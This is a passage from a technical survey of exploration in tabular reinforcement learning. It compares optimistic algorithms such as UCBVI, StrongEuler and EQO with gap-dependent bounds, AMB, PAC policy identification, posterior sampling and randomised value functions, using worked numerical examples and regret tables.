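
A small bonus reduces exploration in most runs, but it makes the agent more likely to abandon the best action after bad luck and lose reward for the rest of the run. In bandits, Fan and Glynn found that algorithms tuned for the lowest possible logarithmic regret can have regret above x with probability roughly 1/x, so very large losses are not that rare.

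*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) studies a version of UCBVI with larger bonuses than usual, in which 0.35S + μK^α replaces the logarithm in the bonus, where μ is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. The bound on expected regret is proportional to S + K^α and inversely proportional to the smallest gap between the best action and any other. The probability that optimism ever fails is at most SAHK · exp(−2μK^α).

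With a million episodes and μ = 1, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 increases K^α from 32 to 1,000. In the running example, this makes the bound on expected regret 24 times as large and reduces the failure bound from about 10^−19 to 10^−860. The extra exploration has no practical benefit here, because 10^−19 is already small enough for any practical purpose. Similar results hold for Q-learning.

Their bound's dependence on H is doubtful. The theorem for UCBVI states that the expected regret grows as H³, but the proof sketch in the same paper gives H⁶. *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Oh, 2026) also quotes H⁶ and calls the bound loose.

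Lee and Oh's own approach is to prove one bound that holds for every δ at the same time. Their algorithm, EQO+, uses the smaller of c₁/n and c₂/√n as its bonus, and neither constant needs to contain δ. In a bandit with A arms, K rounds and noise of variance at most 1, using only c₁/n gives a regret of at most about

K · ln(4/δ)/c₁ + 1.5c₁A

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ. For 4 arms and 10,000 rounds, this works out as follows:

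| c₁ | Bound on average regret | Exceeded in at most 1 run in 1,000 | Exceeded in at most 1 run in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,313 | 4,267 | 7,721 |
| 50 | 777 | 1,959 | 3,340 |
| 200 | 1,319 | 1,615 | 1,960 |

Of the three constants, 50, which is √(K/A), gives the lowest average regret. Someone who cares more about the worst run in a million would choose 200 and accept a higher average. Lee and Oh show that, for constants of order √(K/A) or more, no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. With c₁ = √(K/A), the expected regret is of order √(AK) and the high-probability bound is of order √(AK) · log(1/δ). Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had conjectured that an algorithm could achieve both bounds.

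The same approach can avoid a factor of log K in the expected regret. The expected regret is at most the average of the bound over all δ between 0 and 1, and the average of ln(1/δ) is 1. An agent with δ = 1/K built into its bonus has ln K instead of 1, and ln K is 13.8 for a million episodes. For episodic problems, the bound for EQO+ still has a factor of √(log K) from summing the 1/n bonuses.

Using the smaller of c₁/n and c₂/√n as the bonus, instead of c₁/n alone, improves regret on easy problems. If c₂/√n is a Hoeffding bonus, regret grows only logarithmically with K when the gaps are large, and the √K rate still holds on hard problems. In the unluckiest runs, however, the regret bound grows as a power of 1/δ instead of with its logarithm, because the smaller bonus gives less protection against early bad luck than c₁/n, which is large at low visit counts.

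### Are these algorithms still optimistic?

Measured against the definition by Simchowitz and Jamieson, the algorithms here differ only in how their estimates compare with Q★.

| Algorithm | Zero at the end, greedy play | Estimates compared with the true optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | Yes | Never below, with probability 1 − δ |
| UCBVI with a K^α bonus | Yes | Never below, with a much higher probability |
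| EQO | Yes | At most 1.5λH below, with probability 1 − δ |
| MORE-UCBVI | Yes | At the start, below by order H²/√B on average |

EQO is closer to the definition of optimism than it appears in the table. Adding 1.5λH to every estimate at steps 1 to H, while leaving the value after the last step at zero, does not change the order of the actions, so the agent plays the same policy. The new values are at least V★, and the same proof, applied to each action, shows that the new Q-values are at least Q★. EQO therefore acts greedily on Q-values that are optimistic in the full sense. The shift raises the surplus at the last step by 1.5λH, which equals the regret that the underestimates can add.

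Shifting the estimates upward proves little by itself, since adding H makes any algorithm's estimates optimistic. The shift is informative for EQO because it is a known amount that shrinks as K grows. MORE-UCBVI has no such known amount, because its proof bounds only the average shortfall, and the shortfall in a particular run depends on chance. MORE-UCBVI still explores like an optimistic algorithm, in that it gives untried actions the highest possible value, adds a bonus that shrinks with experience and never acts at random.

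## Where optimism explores too much

The worst-case rate √(H³SAK) comes from problems designed to be as hard as possible for a given K, with gaps that shrink as K grows. In an ordinary problem the gaps are fixed, and an agent stops losing reward once it has enough data to tell the best action from the others.

A bandit learner loses about ln(1/δ)/(2 × 0.1) on an arm with a gap of 0.1 before dropping it. With δ = 1/K², where K is the number of rounds, that is about 92 over 10,000 rounds and 138 over a million. The loss grows by half, while √K grows tenfold. A gap-dependent regret bound describes this slow growth with the form C · log K, where C depends on the problem's gaps. Xu, Ma and Du (2021), in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap*, name chess, tic-tac-toe and the Atari game Freeway as problems with clear gaps.

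EULER's variance-based bound also adapts to the problem, but its leading term still generally grows like √K. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* points out that a gap-dependent bound grows much more slowly for large K.

In problems with several steps, the regret of an episode still equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions the agent takes. In the two-step example, an agent that always stays takes one action with a gap of 0.05 and one with a gap of 0, so it loses 0.05 per episode. But an agent can judge an action only if it knows the values of later states. Earlier logarithmic bounds therefore assumed that the agent would keep visiting every state, or held only after a number of episodes that could be exponentially large. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved bounds for optimistic algorithms without either restriction.

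### Setting small surpluses to zero

The worst-case proof adds up every surplus on the agent's path. A surplus of order 1/√n never reaches zero, so the sum keeps growing like √K. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that the proof can replace small surpluses with zero, an operation they call clipping. If gap_min is the smallest positive gap in the problem, a surplus counts only when it is at least

max{gap_min/(2H), gapₕ(s, a)/(4H)}.

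The regret of an episode is then at most 2e (about 5.4) times the expected sum of the remaining surpluses. The argument treats suboptimal and optimal actions differently.

- **Inferior actions.** An optimistic agent takes an inferior action only if its overestimate is at least as large as the gap. The overestimate is the surplus plus the average overestimate at the next step. With H = 10 and a gap of 0.5, a surplus of 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.0125, so the later overestimates must make up at least 0.49. The proof drops the surplus and raises the later terms by about 2% to compensate. Such increases multiply to at most a constant over the whole episode.
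- **Best actions.** These have a gap of zero, so the proof needs another threshold. If the agent makes a mistake during an episode, it loses at least gap_min. Subtracting gap_min/(2H) from each of the H surpluses removes at most half of that loss, so the remaining surpluses still account for the other half.

Clipping reduces the growth of the total surplus from √K to log K. If the surplus of the action with gap 0.5 is 5/√n, it falls below the clipping threshold of 0.0125 after 160,000 visits. The surpluses add up to about 4,000 by then, and later visits add nothing. Without clipping, the sum would reach 10,000 after a million visits and keep growing. In general, a surplus of c/√n contributes at most about 8Hc²/gap after clipping. The log K comes from c², which contains the logarithm from the bonus.

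The resulting bound for StrongEuler has three terms, each multiplied by logarithms.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sum of H³/gap(s, a) over actions that are never optimal | Learning to avoid inferior actions |
| H³ · (number of optimal state-action pairs)/gap_min | Surpluses of the best actions |
| H⁴SA · max{S, H} | Burn-in |

These formulas assume time-homogeneous transitions. If we rewrite a stage-dependent problem as one with HS states, the first sum runs over all SAH entries, and the other two terms grow by factors of up to H and H². The full theorem takes the smaller of the C · log K bound and the worst-case bound, which matters because the C · log K bound can be larger for small K.

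The first term is close to the best possible. For any set of gaps, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct a problem on which every reasonable algorithm has regret of at least order H²/gap, summed over the inferior actions. The second term is at least of order S/gap_min even if only one state has a small gap, because every state has at least one optimal action.

### Why separate caution adds up

Simchowitz and Jamieson built a problem on which the optimistic algorithms of the time must incur the second term, so it is not an artefact of the proof. Each episode has two steps. At the first, the agent goes left or right and lands in one of S states on that side, chosen uniformly at random. At the second, one action gives no reward, and the other gives an average reward of 0.5 on the left and 0.5 + ε on the right. The rewards are noisy, and the agent has to learn them.

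Going left has a gap of ε, and every wrong action at the second step has a gap of at least 0.5, so the sum of inverse gaps is of order S + 1/ε. With S = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for optimistic algorithms is of order S/ε, or 100,000.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose that the left rewards are 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, and that the agent has gone left a million times. It has visited each of the 100 left states about 10,000 times, so the standard error of its average reward in each is 0.0025. A bonus of four standard errors adds 0.01 to each state's value. The value of going left is the average of the 100 state values, so it is also about 0.01 too high, which is ten times the true difference between left and right. Whenever the estimate for going right falls below about 0.51 as it approaches the true value of 0.501,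 the agent goes left again.

Yet the data already contain a much better answer. The errors in the 100 averages are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The average of all million rewards has a standard error of 0.00025, a quarter of the 0.001 gap. The bonuses are all positive, so they cannot cancel, and together they far exceed the likely error in the combined estimate.

To bring the bonus in every left state down to 0.001, the agent needs 100 times as many visits. It then goes left 100 million times and loses 0.001 each time, for a total loss of 100,000. An agent that pooled the rewards across the left states could stop after about a million visits and lose 1,000.

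This does not contradict the worst-case guarantees. For 201 states, two actions, two steps and 100 million episodes, √(H³SAK) is about 567,000, well above a regret of 100,000. The loss also builds up slowly, since an agent that goes left loses only 0.2% of the possible reward. Over a million episodes it cannot lose more than 1,000 in this way.

The theorem requires ε to be small compared with 1/S and covers algorithms that, with high probability, never underestimate a reward. It does not cover EQO, because EQO's bonus eventually falls below the estimation error. However, EQO's constant grows like √K, and the loss from trying an inferior action grows with it, so EQO does not avoid the problem if the aim is logarithmic regret.

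### An algorithm that pools later states

Simchowitz and Jamieson asked whether a differently designed algorithm could avoid the S/ε term. Xu and colleagues responded with a new algorithm, Adaptive Multi-step Bootstrap (AMB). It keeps an upper and a lower estimate for every table entry and discards an action when its upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate. A state is "decided" when only one action is left.

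In a decided state, the AMB agent already knows which action to take, so it no longer needs a separate value estimate there. After taking an action, it adds up the rewards it collects until it reaches an undecided state or the episode ends. Its Q-learning target is this sum plus the estimated value of the undecided state and a single bonus.

In the left-right problem, the agent soon identifies the best action in every second-step state, because the gaps there are at least 0.5. From then on, it estimates the value of going left from the rewards of whole episodes. This estimate is the pooled average, with one bonus instead of 100 separate ones.

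AMB also chooses differently among the remaining actions, taking the one with the largest difference between its upper and lower estimates. A greedy agent would neglect an action whose upper estimate is slightly lower than another's, so it could not narrow that action's estimates enough to discard it. AMB is therefore not optimistic by the definition used here, although its upper estimates are meant to stay at or above Q★.

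Xu and colleagues state a regret bound that replaces the number of optimal actions in the second term with the number of *tied* optimal actions, those in states with more than one best action. If every state has a unique best action, the term disappears. The bound has a worse dependence on H than StrongEuler's. The algorithm also caps each updated Q-value at H, but the proof uses a formula for these values that omits the cap. A capped estimate can be lower than the formula implies, so this step of the proof needs repair.

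The term for ties is unavoidable. Xu and colleagues prove this with a binary tree in which the agent walks from the root to a leaf and then picks one of A actions. One action at one leaf has an expected reward higher than all the others by a small amount ε. With 64 leaves and 10 actions each, the agent faces a bandit with 640 arms and has to test them all. Only 15 state-action pairs have a positive gap. These are the wrong turns at the six branching points on the way to the best leaf and the nine inferior actions at that leaf. At every other leaf, all actions are equally good. The sum of inverse gaps is therefore 15/ε, while the regret must be on the order of the number of state-action pairs divided by ε. This construction does not work in a contextual bandit, because the agent's actions there do not determine the next state.

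### Better analyses of the same algorithms

Other researchers showed, without changing the algorithms, that their regret is often lower than earlier bounds suggested. Dann and colleagues observed that an agent does not need to learn to act well in states that it reaches only through a serious mistake. In their example, a driver runs a red light at a crowded intersection, and a crash becomes inevitable however the driver steers. Because steering then makes little difference to the outcome, the steering actions have tiny gaps and add a lot to the earlier bounds. But the agent only has to learn not to run the light.

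They replace the gap with a "return gap", which is the larger of the action's own gap and 1/H times the smallest total of gaps up to and including the action, among policies that reach the action and make at least one mistake by then. Suppose that H = 2, running the light has a gap of 0.5, and steering badly afterwards has a gap of 0.001. The return gap of bad steering is then about 0.25, so its share of the bound falls from 1,000 to 4, ignoring logarithms. If an entry's own action is best and the agent can reach it only through best actions, its return gap is zero and it does not appear in the bound.

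Dann and colleagues say that this new analysis of StrongEuler does not aim to remove the S/ε term. The left-right problem shows why. The agent reaches the left states through a mistake that lowers the return by only 0.001, so the return gap of the best action in each of them is 0.0005. The 100 left states therefore still contribute 100/0.0005 = 200,000.

They also prove that optimism can explore too much even when transitions are deterministic. On one deterministic problem, regret of order log(K)/ε is possible, but any optimistic algorithm has regret of at least order S · log(1/δ)/ε. They trace such failures to problems with more than one optimal policy.

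Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, compare whole policies instead of single actions. The policy gap Γ_min is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the best of the policies that are not optimal. They prove that UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus has an expected regret of at most about

(4H⁴SA/Γ_min) · log(4SAHK²).

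The algorithm is again unchanged. The bound helps when small gaps occur only in states the best policy never visits. In the 64-leaf tree, suppose that one leaf action in the left half has reward 0.001, one in the right half has reward 0.5, and all others have reward 0. The smallest action gap is 0.001, but Γ_min is 0.499 because every policy that goes left is far worse than the best one. The agent can stop exploring the left half without ever finding its best leaf.

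A policy whose only mistake is in a rarely visited state has a small gap. If the agent reaches a state with probability 0.001 and the wrong action there has a gap of 0.5, the minimum policy gap Γ_min is at most 0.0005. The bound is then loose, even if every action gap is large.

The same paper also shows that ties are harmless if the best policy visits every state with positive probability. The lower bound is then at most a sum of inverse gaps, multiplied by powers of H, whether or not some actions are tied. An agent that mostly plays well visits every state anyway, so it only has to try out the inferior actions. The harmful ties in the tree are in leaves that the best policy never visits.

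The table gives the four upper bounds for the left-right problem with 100 states on each side and ε = 0.001. It omits constants, logarithms, variances, powers of H and StrongEuler's burn-in term.

| Bound | What is new | Main terms | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and Jamieson | Analysis | Inverse gaps + optimal actions/gap_min | 202,000 |
| Dann and colleagues | Analysis | Inverse return gaps | 201,000 |
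| Tirinzoni and colleagues | Analysis | SA/Γ_min | 402,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Algorithm | Inverse gaps + tied optimal actions/gap_min + SA | 1,800 |

Only the new algorithm gets below 100,000. The lower bound applies to the other three, so no sharper analysis could bring them below that figure. The same limit applies to newer refinements. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines a separate minimum gap for each step, where most earlier papers use one for the whole problem. In the example, the minimum gap is 0.001 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. But no valid bound for an optimistic algorithm covered by the theorem can use only the 0.5 gap for the left states, because the total would then be far below 100,000.

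In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) find a similar inefficiency outside the tabular setting, in problems whose transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. They bound the expected regret of a slightly modified version of LSVI-UCB++, an existing optimistic algorithm, by d²H³/gap_min + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that a class of algorithms whose bonuses stay active throughout learning must incur regret of order d²H³/gap_min on some problems. Their lower bound for arbitrary algorithms is only dH³ log K/gap_min.

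With 10 features, an optimistic algorithm could therefore explore up to ten times as much as necessary, but nobody has shown that another algorithm can do better. The remainder d⁶H⁵ is also large. With d = H = 10, the leading term exceeds it only if the smallest gap is below one millionth.

### Earning reward and finding the best policy

All these algorithms aim to lose little reward while they learn. Sometimes only the final policy matters, for example when the agent trains in a simulator where mistakes do no harm. The usual formulation is PAC ("probably approximately correct"), in which the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy within ε of the best after as few episodes as possible.

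Picking at random one of the policies a low-regret algorithm has played finds a near-optimal policy at the optimal worst-case rate. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) show in *Beyond No Regret* that this approach can be arbitrarily slow on particular problems. Their example has a starting state with two actions. The better action usually leads to a common state but leads to a rare one with a small probability p. The worse action always leads to the rare state. To know the best policy, the agent has to learn the best action in both the common and the rare state.

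Suppose that p = 0.01, two actions in the rare state differ by 0.01, and the worse starting action loses 0.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs 10,000 visits to the rare state to tell the two actions apart. A low-regret agent almost always takes the better starting action, so it needs about a million episodes. An agent that deliberately takes the worse one needs 10,000 episodes. It loses about 5,000 in reward, but that loss does not count against it here.

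If the slow agent chooses the wrong action in the rare state, it loses only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per episode on average. The difference between the two agents therefore matters only if someone needs an optimal or very nearly optimal policy.

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose MOCA, an algorithm that does not rely on optimism. It looks for policies that reach poorly understood states as quickly as possible, estimates the values of actions there from the rewards it collects, and discards the inferior actions. The number of episodes it needs depends on the gaps and on how easily the agent can reach each state, and the leading term never exceeds the worst-case rate.

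Optimism still works well for finding a good policy in some problems. In *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) reanalyze an optimistic algorithm, BPI-UCRL, and show that it is close to optimal when transitions are deterministic. In that case, a fixed policy reaches a state either always or never, so the agent does not have to wait for a rare event. They also prove that, for a particular problem, the difficulty of finding a good policy has no simple relation to the difficulty of keeping regret low.

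For years it was hard to say how good these methods were because, as *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, there was no general lower bound for particular problems to compare them with. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) describes an algorithm, PIPS, that finds the exact best policy in the smallest possible number of episodes in the limit as δ goes to zero, provided that the best policy is unique.

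In each episode, the PIPS agent computes the best policy for its estimated model. It then draws random models consistent with its data until it finds one in which that policy is not the best, and explores to tell the two models apart. The computation takes on the order of S²AH operations per episode, about the same as UCBVI's planning. The earlier method PEDEL has to list every deterministic policy, which is impossible in practice for all but the smallest problems.

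## Posterior sampling and randomised values as alternatives

An optimistic agent acts as if the best case its data allow were true, whereas an agent that uses posterior sampling draws one plausible case at random and acts on that. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between two options. It received little attention for most of the next 80 years, as *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) notes.

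In the two-arm example, arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B has paid 1 only once in four pulls. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate for B as equally likely. After one success and three failures, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(2, 4) posterior with mean 1/3. Before each round, the learner draws a success rate from this distribution and pulls B if the draw is above 0.5. This happens in 19% of draws, so the learner typically returns to B within a few rounds, whereas an optimistic learner returns immediately and a greedy learner never does.

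Posterior sampling explores less as data accumulate, without needing a bonus. After 100 pulls of B with 60 successes, a posterior draw for B exceeds 0.5 with 98% probability. If B had succeeded on 40 of the 100 pulls, the probability would be about 2%, and it would keep falling with further bad results.

### One model per episode

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) does the same with whole decision problems:

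1. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible models.
2. Before each episode, it draws one model from the posterior, which is the prior updated with its data.
3. It computes the best policy for that model by working backwards from the last step.
4. It plays this policy for the whole episode and then updates the posterior.

For transition probabilities, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The agent updates it by counting how often it has reached each next state. In the two-step example, five climbs with two successes turn a uniform prior into Beta(3, 4). The PSRL agent climbs if the success probability in its drawn model is above 3/7, which happens in 49% of draws from this posterior. The greedy agent with the same data has given up climbing.

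The agent keeps the drawn model for the whole episode because reaching a distant reward takes many consistent choices. If it drew a new model at every step, it could start toward the reward and then turn back.

### What takes the place of optimism

Let Vₖ be the optimal value of the drawn model in the starting state. The regret of an episode then splits as it did for the greedy agent:

V★ − V^π = [V★ − Vₖ] + [Vₖ − V^π].

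An optimistic agent makes V★ − Vₖ zero or negative, so the proof can drop it. In PSRL, this difference is zero on average if the true model is a random draw from the agent's prior. Given the data, the true model and the drawn model then have the same probability distribution. The two models usually differ, but any quantity calculated from a model, including its optimal value, has the same average for both.

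With the Beta(2, 4) posterior, for example, the better arm is worth 0.521 on average, both in the learner's draws and across the possible true success rates. The identity holds on average over these rates, weighted by their posterior probability, but not for each rate separately. If B's true rate is 0.6, the draws underestimate the best value by 0.079 on average, and if it is 0.4, they overestimate it by 0.021.

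The other difference, Vₖ − V^π, compares the same policy in the drawn and the true model. It depends on errors along the path the agent takes, and visits reduce those errors. The proof can bound it with any confidence set, which the agent never has to compute. Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy used this argument in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) to prove the first regret bound for PSRL. For stage-dependent transitions the bound becomes H²S√(AK), the same as for UCRL2.

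### Bayesian and worst-case regret

These bounds concern Bayesian regret, the expected regret when the true model is drawn at random from the prior. A worst-case bound holds for every model and therefore for the average over any prior, but the reverse is not true. Suppose PSRL has a Bayesian regret of 200,000 over a million episodes of 10 steps each, and one problem has a prior probability of 1%. The regret on that problem could be as high as 20 million without contradicting the average. Since an agent can lose at most 10 million, the average does not limit the regret on that problem at all. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, raises this concern about Dirichlet priors, under which hard problems may be extremely unlikely.

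The identity also requires the agent to use the right prior. An agent whose prior rules out success rates above 0.5 for arm B will never pull it, and loses 0.1 per round if the true rate is 0.6.

### The case against optimism

In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) argue that optimistic algorithms waste data because they allow for uncertainty in each table entry separately. In their simplest example, which involves no decisions, each episode has two steps. The first step leads with equal probability to one of 2N states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0, so the value of the starting state is 0.5.

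With many such states, an optimistic agent overestimates the starting value because the errors in the separate estimates mostly cancel but the bonuses do not, as in the left-right problem of the previous section.

The set of plausible models behind such an estimate includes extremely unlikely combinations of values. If each of 100 independent rewards has a 2.5% chance of lying above its own range, the chance that all of them do is about 10^−160. Osband and Van Roy describe the set as a box with corners far outside the ellipse that probably contains the true values, and an optimistic agent always picks one of these corners.

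They generated 1,000 episodes from this problem and compared the estimates of UCRL2 and PSRL as the number of states grew. UCRL2's estimates became far too high, even when it knew all transition probabilities, while PSRL's stayed close to the truth. In a drawn model, the values of some states are too high and those of others too low, so the errors mostly cancel. This cancellation should also help in the left-right problem. After a million visits there, the average of 100 independent draws would typically be off by about 0.0004, less than the 0.001 difference between the two actions.

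Caution also adds up over the steps of an episode. If the errors at ten steps are independent, their sum is typically about three times as large as a single error, but the ten bonuses total ten times a single bonus.

Osband and Van Roy expected that any optimistic algorithm as data-efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable. In linear bandits, a related problem, searching an ellipse for the best case can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. They were too pessimistic about the worst-case rate, because UCBVI, which appeared at the same conference in 2017, reaches the minimax rate with ordinary planning. But UCBVI still adds a separate bonus in every state, so their objection holds for individual problems such as the left-right one.

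### The chain experiments

Osband and Van Roy also tested how learning time grows with problem size. They used a chain of N states with episodes of N steps, in which only an agent that goes right at every step can expect a reward. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds on chains of 2 to 100 states, for up to ten million episodes. They measured learning time as the number of episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

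| Algorithm | Predicted learning time | When the chain is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | N⁵ | 32 times |
| Gaussian PSRL | N⁴ | 16 times |
| PSRL | N³ | 8 times |

Gaussian PSRL adds normally distributed noise to each value instead of drawing a model. The predictions come from regret bounds, though the bound for PSRL was only a conjecture. The measured growth matched all three predictions almost exactly. Both sampling algorithms found the best policy with every seed on every chain.

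On other problems, they tested UCFH, BEB and BOLT, three optimistic algorithms published between 2009 and 2015. These did badly as the number of states grew. BOLT performed nearly as well as PSRL on the chain, but on noisy problems it sometimes settled permanently on the wrong action. Shrinking the confidence sets to as little as 1% of their proper size sometimes sped up learning, but the learning time grew with N as before, and some runs with very small sets never learned.

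The tests did not include UCBVI or later algorithms such as EULER, MVP and EQO. They are therefore good evidence that PSRL beats the optimistic algorithms of its time, but much weaker evidence against optimism in general. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) later compared PSRL with UCBVI in a grid world with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps. PSRL had lower regret than UCBVI with either type of bonus, but this was a single environment with four runs.

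### The minimax rate under any prior

Osband and Van Roy also improved the regret bound for PSRL. Converted to stage-dependent transitions, their bound is √(H⁴SAK), or about 632,000 in the running example with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes. This is still a factor of √H above the minimax rate, and the bound requires an independent Dirichlet prior on the transitions of each state-action pair.

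Goo and Hong removed both limitations in September 2026 without changing the algorithm. For every prior and every K, they bound the Bayesian regret by a constant times

√(H³SAK) + S²AH²,

up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the two terms are 200,000 and 40,000. The prior may link any parts of the problem, so that what happens in one state also tells the agent about others. No algorithm can have a better rate for all priors, because a prior can consist entirely of the hard problems from the lower bound.

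A guarantee for every prior is still weaker than a guarantee for every problem, because the theorem assumes that the agent uses the same prior that produced the true model. It does not bound the agent's regret on one particular hard problem when the agent uses a uniform prior.

UCBVI had reached the same rate in 2017, but Osband and Van Roy's theorem does not transfer its guarantee to PSRL. The theorem says that if an optimistic algorithm searches a set of models and its proof follows the standard pattern, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that algorithm's bound. UCBVI does not search a set of models, and its estimates need not be the optimal values of any single model. Its proof controls only the error in the estimated average of V★, whereas a model drawn by PSRL has its own optimal values, which can depend on the same draw as its transition probabilities. Covering all possible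 value functions would bring back the factor of √S that UCBVI avoids.

Goo and Hong's solution is to compare both models with the transition frequencies in the data. Let Pₖ and Vₖ be the transition probabilities and next-step optimal values of the drawn model, P and V★ those of the true model, and P̂ the observed frequencies. Then

(Pₖ − P)Vₖ = (Pₖ − P̂)Vₖ + (P̂ − P)V★ + (P̂ − P)(Vₖ − V★).

- (P̂ − P)V★ is the error that UCBVI's bonus covers. V★ is fixed, so Bernstein's inequality applies without an extra √S.
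- (Pₖ − P̂)Vₖ is the same kind of error for the drawn model. Because both models have the same distribution given the data, the drawn model satisfies the same error bound with the same probability as the true one.
- (P̂ − P)(Vₖ − V★) does need the factor of √S, but it is a product of two errors that both shrink with experience.

The last term is the hardest to bound. Goo and Hong bound the variance of the difference Vₖ − V★ by the transition and reward errors and the regret itself. The regret then appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it leaves the factor of √S only in the remainder. Bounding the variances of Vₖ and V★ separately would add an amount of order H² in every episode, and √S would stay in the leading term.

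The theorem assumes that the agent can draw exactly from the posterior. This is easy with independent Dirichlet priors but may be impractical with a prior that makes all the parameters dependent. The theorem also bounds only the regret averaged over the prior. It does not solve the open problem named by Tiapkin and colleagues, which is to prove a high-probability bound for plain PSRL.

### Noise in the values

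Randomised value functions provide a worst-case guarantee without a prior over models. The best-known algorithm is RLSVI (randomised least-squares value iteration). In each episode, the agent adds independent normally distributed noise to its estimated model's reward for each state, action and step, then plays the best policy for the perturbed model. The agent therefore follows one consistent plan per episode, whereas ε-greedy exploration randomises single actions.

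Russo proved the first worst-case regret bound for RLSVI. Unless the estimated model is badly wrong, the agent's value for the starting state is at least V★ with a probability of at least 16%, the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation. This occasional optimism limits how far the agent's value can fall below V★ on average. If the value is on average 1 too low, it must exceed its own average by 1 or more in at least 16% of draws, so its expected excess over that average is at least 0.16. In general, the average shortfall is at most 6.31 times this excess. The excess depends on how much the noise moves the agent's estimates, and the noise shrinks as the agent collects data.

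However, the noise has to be large. Errors in the estimated model may all have the same sign, while independent noise terms partly cancel, so Russo increases the noise by a factor of √(HS) in his proof, or 10 in the running example. The resulting bound is H³S√S · √(AK), about 63 million in the example, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 10 million. Russo aimed to show that the method learns efficiently at all, not to find the best rate.

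Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the cancellation by drawing a single random number z for each episode. Their algorithm, SSR, sets

Q̄ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ + z · σₕ(s, a),

where r̂ is the average observed reward and σ has the size of a Hoeffding or Bernstein bonus. SSR is thus close to UCBVI with a random multiplier on the bonus. If z is at least 1, as in 16% of episodes, the Hoeffding version is optimistic everywhere unless the data are unusually misleading. If z is negative, the agent subtracts the bonus.

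Because the estimates can be too high or too low, the proof bounds the absolute error and needs overestimates and underestimates to each occur with constant probability. With the Bernstein version, the regret bound is √(H³SAK) + H⁴S²A up to logarithms. The leading term matches the lower bound, but in the running example it outweighs the remainder only after about 400 million episodes, compared with 4 million for UCBVI.

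### The best of several draws

An agent can also draw several times and keep the highest result, as in OPSRL (optimistic posterior sampling) by Tiapkin and colleagues. For every entry, the agent draws J sets of transition probabilities from the posterior and uses the one that gives the highest average next value. A single draw is high enough with a probability of at least about 8%. Their formula gives J = 304 for the running example with δ = 0.01, so the chance that all draws for an entry are too low is about 1 in 80 billion. The estimates are therefore optimistic for all entries and episodes with high probability.

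The 8% holds only because the agent widens the posterior by dividing its visit counts by a constant. In the example this constant is more than 100, so 10,000 visits count as fewer than 100. For every problem, the regret is at most of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithms. An earlier method by Agrawal and Jia needed a number of draws proportional to S and had a weaker bound of H²S√(AK).

Bayes-UCBVI replaces the random draws with a calculation. It sets each estimate to a high quantile of the posterior, a level that draws would almost never exceed. In *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022) describe it as a deterministic version of PSRL. In both Bayes-UCBVI and OPSRL, the prior does not have to describe the real problem. The agent starts as if it had already visited each entry a number of times, always moving to an imaginary state with a reward of 2 per step. In the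 running example, the formulas in the proofs set the number of imaginary visits per entry to more than 200 for Bayes-UCBVI and more than 28,000 for OPSRL.

### How much of this is optimism

OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI meet the full definition of optimism. They replace the bonus formula with the spread of a posterior, which adapts to the variance automatically. If an action's possible next states are worth 5 and 6, for example, posterior draws of its value differ little, so the agent accounts for the low variance without a Bernstein bonus.

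SSR and RLSVI are optimistic only in some episodes, but their proofs depend on those episodes. Zamir and colleagues list SSR as optimistic with high probability, although Xiong and colleagues prove only that it is optimistic with constant probability. So by the strict definition, seven of the ten algorithms in Zamir and colleagues' comparison are optimistic, not eight.

PSRL is the real exception, because neither the algorithm nor the proof pushes the estimates above the true values. The proof instead uses the fact that the two are equal on average, where an optimistic proof would use an inequality. The agent still resembles an optimistic one, because it acts greedily on one table of values for a whole episode and tries uncertain actions when their sampled values happen to be high.

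| Algorithm | Estimates optimistic? | Random draws per episode | Leading term | Guarantee holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
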